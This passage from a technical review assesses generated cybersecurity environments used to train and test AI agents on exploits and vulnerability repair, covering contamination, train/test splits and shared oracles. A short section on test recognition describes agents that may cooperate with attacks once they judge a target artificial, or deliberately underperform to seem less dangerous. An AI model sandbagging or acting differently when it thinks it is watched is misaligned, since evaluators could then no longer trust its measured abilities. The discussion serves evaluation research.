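|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | Gemma 4 31B | 6.0% → 10.7% | 2.6% → 5.2% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | GPT-5.4-mini | 6.0% → 9.3% | 2.6% → 9.1% |
| Gemma 4 12B | Gemma 4 31B | 8.7% → 16.0% | 3.9% → 6.1% |
| Gemma 4 12B | GPT-5.4-mini | 8.7% → 16.7% | 3.9% → 12.8% |
| Gemma 4 31B | Gemma 4 31B | 58.0% → 64.7% | 12.2% → 12.4% |
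| Gemma 4 31B | GPT-5.4-mini | 58.0% → 72.7% | 12.2% → 14.8% |

The gains on SEC-bench range from 3.3 to 14.7 points. The gains on PatchEval are smaller in four of the six cases, and the smallest, 0.2 points, is equivalent to less than one task. All twelve changes are positive, which is more convincing than any of the small gains alone, but the six cases are not fully independent because they share three untrained models and two sets of recordings.

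For comparison, Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo*, trained agents on challenges written by people. They packaged 658 challenges from past competitions in containers. Two open-weight models, DeepSeek-V3-0324 and Qwen3-Coder, solved 274 of them, sometimes with published solutions as hints. Zhuo and colleagues then fine-tuned three smaller Qwen3 models on 486 recordings of successful attempts, with any hints removed.

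*Cyber-Zero* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does not use a running environment. One copy of DeepSeek-V3-0324 plays the competitor, while another reads a published solution and makes up the terminal's responses, occasionally adding a hint. This produced 9,464 simulated recordings.

CTF-Dojo and Cyber-Zero tested their models on the same 323 tasks from InterCode-CTF, NYU CTF Bench and Cybench. Qwen3-32B improved from 22.0% to 31.9% with CTF-Dojo and to 33.4% with Cyber-Zero. A simulated terminal like Cyber-Zero's can therefore be good enough for teaching competition tasks, at least with almost 20 times as many recordings as CTF-Dojo used. It would be less suitable for RL, because the reward has to depend on whether an attack really works.

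Training on CTF-Dojo also produced uneven gains. The 32B model solved 32 more tasks, but half of them were in InterCode-CTF, the easiest of the three test sets. On the university-level tasks of NYU CTF Bench, it still solved only 10.4%, up from 4.7%.

### The results by distance from training

The table lists the tests roughly from most to least similar to the training tasks. It gives the range where a study trained several versions.

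| Training | Test | What is new in the test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random-Crypto | Generated puzzles (Pass@8) | Keys and stories | 10% or 35% | 88–90% |
| unix-ctf | Generated containers | Hiding techniques | 11.6% | 27.6–43.6% |
| VAST | Five targets by the same developer | Flaws and software | 0% | 5.1–14.1% (means) |
| CTF-Dojo | Three competition sets | Competitions | 13.3–22.0% | 18.9–31.9% |
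| Cyber-Zero | Three competition sets | Competitions, and a real terminal | 13.3–22.0% | 23.2–33.4% |
| CyberForge | SEC-bench (repair) | Natural flaws | 6.0–58.0% | 9.3–72.7% |
| unix-ctf | InterCode-CTF | Human-made tasks of many kinds | 23% | 23–32% |
| Random-Crypto | picoCTF (Pass@8) | Human-made tasks, mostly not cryptographic | 7% or 10% | 8–18% |
| CyberForge | PatchEval (repair) | Natural flaws and programming languages | 2.6–12.2% | 5.2–14.8% |
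| Random-Crypto | AICrypto (Pass@8) | Multiple-choice questions | 4% | 3–19% |

The tests differ in difficulty and scoring, so comparing rows within a study is safer than comparing them across studies. For Random-Crypto and unix-ctf, gains were smaller on tests less like the training environments. Random-Crypto's gain was at least 53 points on its own puzzles but at most 11 on picoCTF. One version of the unix-ctf model gained 32 points on the held-out techniques and none on InterCode-CTF. CyberForge fits this pattern less well, because its two smaller models gained more on PatchEval than on SEC-bench when they learned from GPT-5.4-mini.

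### Which controls the studies have

A higher score after training can mean that the model learned the test's tool format, that it copied the habits of a stronger model, or that it became better at security work. Each study has a control that helps separate these explanations, and each lacks an important one:

| Study | Most useful control | Most important gap |
|---|---|---|
| Random-Crypto | Separate records of formatting, working code and correct answers | A model rewarded only for format and working code |
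| unix-ctf | A version that learned without a teacher | A version that learned only from the recordings |
| CyberForge | A model trained on its own successes | Equal training on ordinary bugs |
| VAST | Three runs per training set | More targets that the trained models can solve |
| CTF-Dojo | Tests at several amounts of training data | A model trained on its own successes |
| Cyber-Zero | Eight models with different starting abilities | An equal number of real recordings |

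### Learning the tool format

A model can fail a security task because it doesn't know the attack, or because it writes commands in a form that the test software doesn't accept. Scores also depend on the test setup. Untrained Qwen3-8B solved 23% of InterCode-CTF in the unix-ctf study but 41.8% in the tests by Zhuo and colleagues, who used different test software, allowed 40 turns instead of 20, and left out nine tasks that wouldn't start. This difference of 19 points is twice the gain of the best unix-ctf version.

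In *Cyber-Zero*, Zhuo and colleagues trained SWE-agent-LM, a version of Qwen2.5-Coder that other researchers had already fine-tuned to repair ordinary bugs. Before this training, the 7B version solved none of the 323 tasks, while the original Qwen2.5 model solved 10.8%. Afterwards, they solved almost the same share, 16.7% and 16.8% respectively, so SWE-agent-LM's gain was almost three times as large. Most likely, the earlier fine-tuning had tied SWE-agent-LM's habits to other software, and the new training undid this. The same problem may have contributed to the very low scores of software-engineering models on CyberGym.

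Random-Crypto's multiple-choice result probably has little to do with cryptography. Each question offers four to eight answers. If one of them is correct, eight random guesses would include it at least 66% of the time. The untrained model scored 4% and the best trained version 19%, so most failures probably came from how the models gave their answers.

The training records of Muzsai and colleagues are more informative. A model could earn up to 0.8 points for good formatting and working code, and 1.0 for the correct flag. The share of correctly formatted answers rose from about 40% to nearly 80% within 50 steps, and most of the improvement in running code without errors came in the first 30. The share of correct flags rose more slowly, from 10% to 30% over the whole run. It kept rising after formatting had levelled off, so the model must have learned more than formatting. That could still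 include better tool use, because at first the model often wrote working code but made up an answer without waiting for the code's output.

*CyberForge* measures how often agents test a repair after making it. Before training, the 12B model tested its repairs on only 20.7% of SEC-bench tasks. It typically made 14 edits without testing any, and its output was badly formatted on 38 tasks. After training, it tested its repairs on 82.7% of tasks, but its success rate on the tasks where it did so hardly changed. This model's gain therefore came from learning to carry more tasks through to testing rather than from making better repairs.

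The 31B model, by contrast, improved mostly because its repairs got better. Before training, it tested its repairs on 139 of the 150 tasks and solved 87 of those. After learning from GPT-5.4-mini, it tested them on all 150 and solved 109. At its old success rate, testing on all 150 would have given about 94 successes, so roughly seven of the 22 extra successes came from testing on more tasks and 15 from better repairs.

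CyberForge also rewrote the recordings to use SEC-bench's commands and file locations, which gave the models practice with that test's format. PatchEval uses a different environment, so this practice is less likely to explain the gains there, though both tests used the same agent software as the recordings.

### Copying a stronger teacher

SFT may teach a model to work the way its teacher does without improving its understanding of the problems. *CyberForge* shows some copying of this kind. The teacher, GPT-5.4-mini, edited a file and tested the result in a single command in 51% of its turns. The 12B model did this in 7% of its turns before learning from the teacher and in 55% afterwards. After learning from the same teacher, the smallest model solved 14 SEC-bench tasks, all of which the teacher could also solve, but none of the nine it had solved before.

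Gemma 4 31B improved from 87 to 97 tasks on SEC-bench after training on its own successful recordings, so a stronger teacher can't explain the whole effect. Its PatchEval score stayed almost the same. Training on GPT-5.4-mini's recordings helped it more on both tests, but there were 36% more of those recordings, so the larger gains may not be due to the teacher's quality alone.

The number of recordings can matter a great deal. The 12B model scored 3.6% on SEC-bench after training on 220 recordings from the larger Gemma model, which was lower than before training, but 16.0% after training on all 880.

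Random-Crypto and the RL-only version of unix-ctf used no teacher model, so their gains can't come from imitation. CTF-Dojo and Cyber-Zero did use teachers, and their best models slightly outperformed DeepSeek-V3-0324, which solved 30.3% of the 323 tasks. But the teachers had hints in some of the recorded attempts the students trained on, so the students were imitating better work than the teachers usually produced without hints.

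### Learning the skill

The RL-only version of unix-ctf is the strongest evidence that generated attack tasks teach a skill. It had no teacher, and its success rate more than doubled on techniques absent from its training. Bradway and colleagues don't report how much of this gain comes from better use of the tools, which were the same in training and testing.

A closer test of one held-out technique used only the version that had started with recordings. In 30 trials, this version found 20 flags, compared with eight for the untrained model, and needed 5.0 turns per success instead of 10.5. The faster successes suggest that the model had learned where to look, but it may have learned this from Haiku.

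For repair, the best evidence is the 31B model's higher success rate on tasks where it tested its work. This doesn't necessarily mean that the model learned about security, because training on recordings of ordinary bug repairs might have made it equally careful at reading code and checking edits. *CyberForge* doesn't include this comparison, although SWE-smith's generated bugs could supply the tasks.

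Separating the effect of planted vulnerabilities from that of general practice would require three copies of the same model. The first would practise only the tool format, the second would learn from repairs of ordinary bugs, and the third would learn from repairs of planted vulnerabilities. All three should get the same amount of training in the same agent software, with several runs each. If the third copy did best on natural vulnerabilities from unfamiliar projects, it would have learned something from the planted ones that it could not have learned from general practice alone.

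## What goes wrong when one generator supplies both training and test?

An agent trained and tested on tasks from the same generator can get a high score by learning how that generator builds them. Its score is then a poor guide to how it would do on other software.

Sharing a generator still has advantages. A new random seed changes the flags, web addresses and account names, so an agent can't pass by replaying stored answers. VAST also changes these details whenever someone resets a running service, although Wan did not measure how much protection this gives. Using one pipeline also saves a lot of labour. Luo and colleagues report that CVE-Factory rebuilds a known vulnerability in 48 minutes on average, compared with 5 to 24 hours for an expert. And if training and test tasks have the same format, an agent won't fail merely because the test requires an unfamiliar command. *CyberForge* gives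 this kind of alignment as its reason for copying the task format of its main benchmark.

### What fresh seeds leave unchanged

Changing the seed leaves most of a generated service unchanged. In VAST, 35 of the 76 core topics run on one shared body of code, which logs users in and enforces the procedure before passing a request to the flawed code. Wan checked all 40 compiled topics at one of the upper difficulty levels and found that in each, an agent can get the addresses and field names for the procedure in three requests: register, log in, and read the catalogue. This makes the tasks fairer, but it also lets an agent start every task the same way. The services also share error codes for a missing header, an unbalanced record and a cancelled draft. An agent that learned these codes in training could correct its mistakes faster in the test.

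RangeFactory always puts one vulnerable machine in each of three network layers, so an agent can learn to expect exactly three vulnerable machines. Every unix-ctf flag starts with the same characters.

CVE-Factory's reference repairs tend to change individual lines, whereas experts usually replace whole blocks of code. Luo and colleagues found that when a flaw has several valid repairs, the tests sometimes check for the behaviour of the repair that CVE-Factory's own agents chose. An agent trained on these tasks could learn which kind of repair passes, and then score higher on CVE-Factory's tests than an equally good agent trained elsewhere.

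### How the split changes the score

Let *s* be the share of test instances whose family also occurred in training. If an agent solves a proportion *p*₁ of the instances from familiar families and *p*₂ of those from new families, its expected score is

*s* *p*₁ + (1 − *s*) *p*₂

A common split randomly assigns 80% of a data set's instances to training and the rest to testing. VAST has about 19 instances per family, so a test instance's family is absent from training only if the other 18 instances in that family also landed in the test set. The probability of that is 0.2¹⁸, or about one in four trillion, so *s* is practically 1.

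Suppose that an agent solves 60% of the instances from familiar families and 10% of those from new ones. These rates are invented, but they show how quickly a random split hides the difference:

| Instances per family | *s* | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10% |
| 2 | 0.8 | 50% |
| 4 | 0.992 | 59.6% |
| 19 | Practically 1 | 60% |

With families as large as VAST's, an agent that would solve only 10% of the tasks from a new family scores 60% on the test. Generating more test instances doesn't help, because it only narrows the margin of error around 60%.

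The same formula applies to anything else that training and test might share. Splitting VAST by family would reduce *s* to 0 for the flaws but leave it at 1 for the procedure that comes before them. Sharing the procedure could matter just as much, since Wan's written guide to it raised success from 13% to 84%.

### Earlier evidence from games and vulnerability detection

Researchers first met this problem in video games. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI used CoinRun, a simple game in which a character runs and jumps through computer-generated levels to reach a coin. They trained agents on fixed sets of 100 to 16,000 levels and tested them on new ones. Agents trained on fewer than 4,000 levels did much worse on new levels than on their training levels, and some gap remained at 16,000. In some of the 16 games in the same group's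 later Procgen benchmark, agents needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap.

These numbers don't apply directly to cyber agents. The game agents learned from scratch, whereas a language model has already been trained on a lot of text about computers. The new levels also came from the same generator as the training levels, so even an agent that scored equally well on both had only shown that it could play that generator's levels.

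*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) describes agents trained on CoinRun, a game that normally puts the coin at the far end of each level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents often ran past it to the end. Testing on new levels from the original generator could not have revealed this, because running to the end always led to the coin. A cyber agent could fail in the same way if its training flags were always in the same kind of place.

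Vulnerability detectors, which classify code as vulnerable or safe, had a similar problem. Researchers had trained many of them partly on small artificial programs written to fixed patterns. In *Deep Learning based Vulnerability Detection* (2020), Chakraborty, Krishna and colleagues tested published detectors on code from the Chromium browser and Debian Linux, and performance fell by more than half. They traced part of the drop to duplicate examples and to detectors learning incidental features, such as variable names. *CyberForge* cites later studies in which detectors trained on single functions did badly on whole projects.

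### How much real training and test sets overlap

**RangeFactory** builds its training data and benchmark from the same 1,148 ranges. Its 5,541 recorded attacks include one successful demonstration for every range, made by an agent with instructions for each exploit. The other 4,393 come from Kimi-K3 working without those instructions. Jiang and colleagues haven't trained a model on these recordings, but one trained on all of them would have seen a successful attack on every range in the benchmark.

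Even if a random fifth of the 287 attack chains were held out for testing, almost all the vulnerabilities in them would also appear in the training chains. Each vulnerability appears in about four chains, so a vulnerability in a test chain is new to the agent only if the other three chains containing it are also held out. The probability of that is less than 1% (0.2³ = 0.008).

Holding out a fifth of the vulnerabilities would be stricter, but a chain would then be fully new only if all three of its vulnerabilities were held out. If the vulnerabilities are combined at random, about two of the 287 chains would qualify for the test, around 147 could be used for training, and the remaining 138 would mix held-out and training vulnerabilities.

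It is better to divide the vulnerabilities between training and test before building any ranges. A fifth of RangeFactory's 239 usable vulnerabilities is 48, and these can fill three slots in more than 100,000 ways. Most of the combinations won't work, but a test set needs only a few hundred that do. This mainly takes extra computing time, about 16 minutes per candidate range.

CVE-Factory produced both the training tasks and a benchmark, LiveCVEBench, in which agents repair 190 recent vulnerabilities. The training tasks come from more than 1,000 other CVEs, 770 from PatchEval's training set and 300 from the public catalogue. Luo and colleagues say the 300 do not overlap with any test set.

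They trained Qwen3-32B on 4,000 recordings of Claude Opus 4.5 working on these tasks. For comparison, they trained another copy on 4,000 recordings from 400 general command-line tasks in SETA. They tested both on LiveCVEBench, on PatchEval, and on Terminal-Bench, a set of general command-line tasks:

| Model | LiveCVEBench | PatchEval | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, untrained | 5.3% | 5.7% | 12.5% |
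| Trained on SETA | 21.7% | 14.6% | 27.5% |
| Trained on CVE-Factory | 35.8% | 23.6% | 28.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 41.3% | 32.1% | 48.8% |

Training on SETA also produced more than half of the gain on LiveCVEBench (16.4 of 30.5 points), so that part can't come from learning patterns specific to CVE-Factory. CVE-Factory's tasks added another 14.1 points on its own benchmark, 9.0 on PatchEval and 1.3 on Terminal-Bench. A shared pipeline could produce these differences, but so could learning about security, since Terminal-Bench contains few security tasks. CVE-Factory's recordings also came from more than twice as many different tasks as SETA's, which may explain part of them.

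PatchEval is the most useful of the three tests here because experts reproduced its vulnerabilities. The 9-point advantage suggests that much of what the model learned is useful outside the pipeline. But PatchEval is not fully external, because most of the training CVEs came from PatchEval's own training set. A version of the model trained only on Python, JavaScript and Go tasks gives better evidence. It solved six LiveCVEBench tasks in C, while the untrained model solved none, so it was doing more than repeating familiar repairs.

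CyberForge used a different group's benchmark, *SEC-bench* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), for its main test. *SEC-bench* used language-model agents to reproduce natural vulnerabilities in C and C++ projects. Of 898 candidates, 200 passed, and these came from 29 projects. Nobody planted these flaws, so CyberForge's injection templates can't have shaped them.

At least six projects that received planted flaws also appear in SEC-bench: mruby, njs, exiv2, libdwarf, libsndfile and jq. They supply 52 of the benchmark's 200 tasks (26%). Of the six, mruby, a compact version of the Ruby programming language, contributes the most tasks (21) and received nine planted flaws. CyberForge tested its models on 150 SEC-bench tasks from 24 projects, so the exact overlap depends on which tasks it used.

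Familiar software probably helps an agent. Luo and colleagues compared vulnerabilities published before and after a model's release. Qwen3-Coder made its first successful edit at step 6.4 on average for the older ones and step 10.3 for the newer ones, a delay they attribute to unfamiliar software. But a few planted flaws can add only a little to what a model already knows about a popular open-source project, so I don't expect the overlap to explain much of CyberForge's gain. Comparing the gains on overlapping and non-overlapping projects would show whether it does, with little extra work.

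A shared oracle is a more serious concern, because the test will miss any of its errors in training. CyberForge and SEC-bench both use sanitizers to decide whether a flaw can still be triggered. SEC-bench accepts a repair if the project compiles and the PoV no longer triggers the sanitizer, so a repair that disables the affected feature could pass.

CyberForge reports PatchEval scores under two criteria, one that requires only that the repair stop the PoV and one that is stricter. Comparing them gives a rough check on whether a lenient oracle inflates the gains. The 12B model taught by Gemma 4 31B gained 4.8 points on the first criterion but only 2.2 on the stricter one. The 31B model trained on its own recordings gained 1.3 and 0.2 points. The other four gains were similar on both criteria. A lenient oracle may therefore inflate some of the gains, but it probably doesn't account for most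 of them.

**VAST** has two training/test splits, and Wan has trained on neither. The weaker one divides 2,012 recorded attacks into 1,396 for training and 616 for testing, and every test attack uses the same random seed. At the main difficulty level, each topic has an average of nine variants with other seeds, so a model would probably have seen nearly every test topic in training.

The other split is between the 42 topics that have every difficulty level and the 39 that lack the middle levels. It also separates the families, because only one family has more than one topic, and all ten of its topics are among the 39. If an agent trained on the 42 and was tested on the 39, no test family would appear in training, although both sets include the upper difficulty levels.

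### When a model takes a test written by its relatives

A generator's language model can affect scores even if nobody trains on the generator's output. A model may score too high on tasks written by a related model, because both tend to produce the same tricks and names. It could also score too low, for instance if the developers kept only tasks that the related model had failed.

CVE-Factory allows a small test of this because Claude models built its tasks. On LiveCVEBench, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 1.66 times as high as MiniMax-M2, the best model from another company in the comparison above. The ratio was also 1.66 on PatchEval, which people built. Claude Sonnet 4 did worse than MiniMax-M2 on LiveCVEBench (20.1% against 24.9%) but better on PatchEval (22.6% against 19.3%). These results show no sign of a family advantage, though they cover few models.

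The trained version of Qwen3-32B learned from Claude's recordings. It scored 87% as high as Claude Opus 4.5 on LiveCVEBench, 74% as high on PatchEval and 59% as high on Terminal-Bench. The copy trained on SETA scored between 46% and 56% as high as Claude on all three. The first model may have picked up habits that work best on tasks from CVE-Factory, but LiveCVEBench and PatchEval each have roughly 200 tasks, so the fall from 87% to 74% could easily be chance.

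DeepSeek-V4-Pro helped to build and select RangeFactory's ranges, and came third of four models on them. Jiang and colleagues take this as evidence against a simple advantage for the builder, but the model might have scored even lower on ranges that another model had built. Measuring the advantage would require each model to build a set of ranges and attack all the sets.

### When an agent recognises the test

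Language models can often tell tests from real use. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues asked models to judge whether recorded interactions came from an evaluation. Given one evaluation and one real interaction, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the evaluation as more test-like 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Models and people both found evaluations easier to spot when the recorded model was working as an agent.

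Generated cyber tasks contain many clues that they are artificial. Tasks in SEC-bench's format include a special command for building the project and triggering the flaw. A RangeBench network has no real employees, and its hidden objectives have no value to anyone. Training on one generator's tasks shows a model many of these clues, so it should recognise other tasks from that generator especially easily.

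An agent that recognizes a target as artificial can score higher because it knows a solution exists. It can keep trying where an attacker on a real system might reasonably give up, and it can search for the flag without understanding the flaw. An agent that normally refuses to attack real systems may also cooperate. But an agent could deliberately do badly to appear less dangerous, and its score would then understate its ability.

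An evaluator can look for these effects by putting natural and planted flaws in the same kind of container, with the same commands and instructions. If removing an obvious clue changes the agent's success rate, recognition probably matters, but an unchanged rate doesn't rule it out, because the agent may have recognised the test from something else.

### When the generator is public

Once a generator is public, other developers can train on its output, deliberately or by accident. An evaluator who has never trained a model could then unknowingly test one on families it has already trained on. Fresh seeds wouldn't help, for the reasons given above. Models that had trained on the generator would score too high, making other models look weaker than they are.

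Luo and colleagues publish CVE-Factory's code, data and models, but they license the data for research only and leave out vulnerabilities that have no patch. Jiang and colleagues keep exploit instructions and full attack recordings separate from the benchmark and restrict access to them. Restricting the recordings makes it harder to train on complete solutions, but a developer with access to the ranges can still record new attacks. An evaluator also can't determine from a licence what a particular model has trained on.

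Keeping tasks secret also prevents outsiders from finding faults in them. Wan had to withdraw seven VAST topics after reading their code. If only a generator's developers can read the code, everyone else has to trust that they have checked it for faults.

### Ways to keep training and test apart

None of the available remedies removes every shared feature, and they differ in cost:

| Remedy | What it addresses | What may still be shared | Main cost |
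|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosing shared parts | Hidden overlap | Everything | A little record-keeping |
| Splitting by family | Familiar flaws | Code, procedure, oracle and the model that wrote the tasks | A less precise score |
| A second generator | The first generator's habits | Source vulnerabilities and language models | Building and checking another pipeline |
| Private templates | Other developers training on the test | Code and style of the public part | Less outside inspection |
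| Recent natural vulnerabilities | The style of planted flaws, and memorised repairs | Software, task format and oracle | Expert time and regular replacement |

Disclosure should come first because it takes little work. A developer can list the source vulnerabilities, flaw families, host projects, language models, agent software and success checks used for training and for testing. The overlap calculations above were possible only because the developers had published most of this information.

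Splitting by family makes the test score less precise. A fifth of VAST's 72 families is about 14, and if an agent solves either all or none of each family, a 50% score has a standard error of 13 percentage points. Testing on the 39-topic side would cover 30 families and reduce the standard error to 9 points. A developer could also test on all 72 families by training five models, each with a different fifth of the families left out, but this takes five times as much training.

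A second generator has to be independent of the first, including in its sources. VAST and RangeFactory both draw on Vulhub, and RangeFactory also uses environments from CVE-Factory, so training on one of these and testing on another could reuse the same vulnerabilities. Building another pipeline mainly takes skilled work to design it and check its output. The computing costs little by comparison, since *CyberForge* estimates that producing its whole collection would cost $433 at commercial model prices.

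With two independent generators, a developer can measure how much a model benefits from meeting the same generator again. Train one copy of the model on generator A and another on B, then test both copies on both. If *S*(A, B) is the score after training on A and testing on B, the average home advantage is

½[*S*(A, A) + *S*(B, B) − *S*(A, B) − *S*(B, A)]

A harder test lowers both copies' scores, and a better training set raises one copy's scores on both tests. Either effect cancels out if it shifts both scores by the same number of points. The comparison in *CVE-Factory* provides only two of the four scores because it doesn't include a test made by SETA's generator.

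Private templates are most useful when a public generator is likely to enter other developers' training data. They won't stay private indefinitely, because testing a commercial model usually means sending the tasks to its developer's servers. An evaluator can publish some template families for inspection and replace the private ones from time to time.

A set of recent natural vulnerabilities can serve as a fixed reference for judging scores on generated tasks. Such vulnerabilities are plentiful, with 7,152 entries added to the public catalogue in December 2025 alone, but turning them into reliable tasks is harder. SEC-bench's agents cost only $0.87 per vulnerability, but two experienced engineers then inspected every accepted task and found 17 that needed correction.

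The vulnerabilities should be newer than the models. Nearly all the models that Luo and colleagues tested did worse on vulnerabilities published after the model's release. Lee and colleagues found no clear effect, with each model's number of solved tasks differing by at most one between older and newer vulnerabilities, but they tested each model on only 15 of each. Newer vulnerabilities may also be harder, so neither result isolates the effect of memorisation.

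A small anchor set can reveal a serious problem. With 100 independent tasks, the standard error is at most 5 percentage points, small enough to distinguish 60% from 10%. A lower score on the anchor doesn't prove that the generator inflated the other score, because the anchor's natural flaws may be harder. The evaluator should therefore test the same model before and after it trains on the generator. If training adds 40 points on new instances from that generator and only 5 on the anchor, most of the improvement probably depends on features of the generated tasks.
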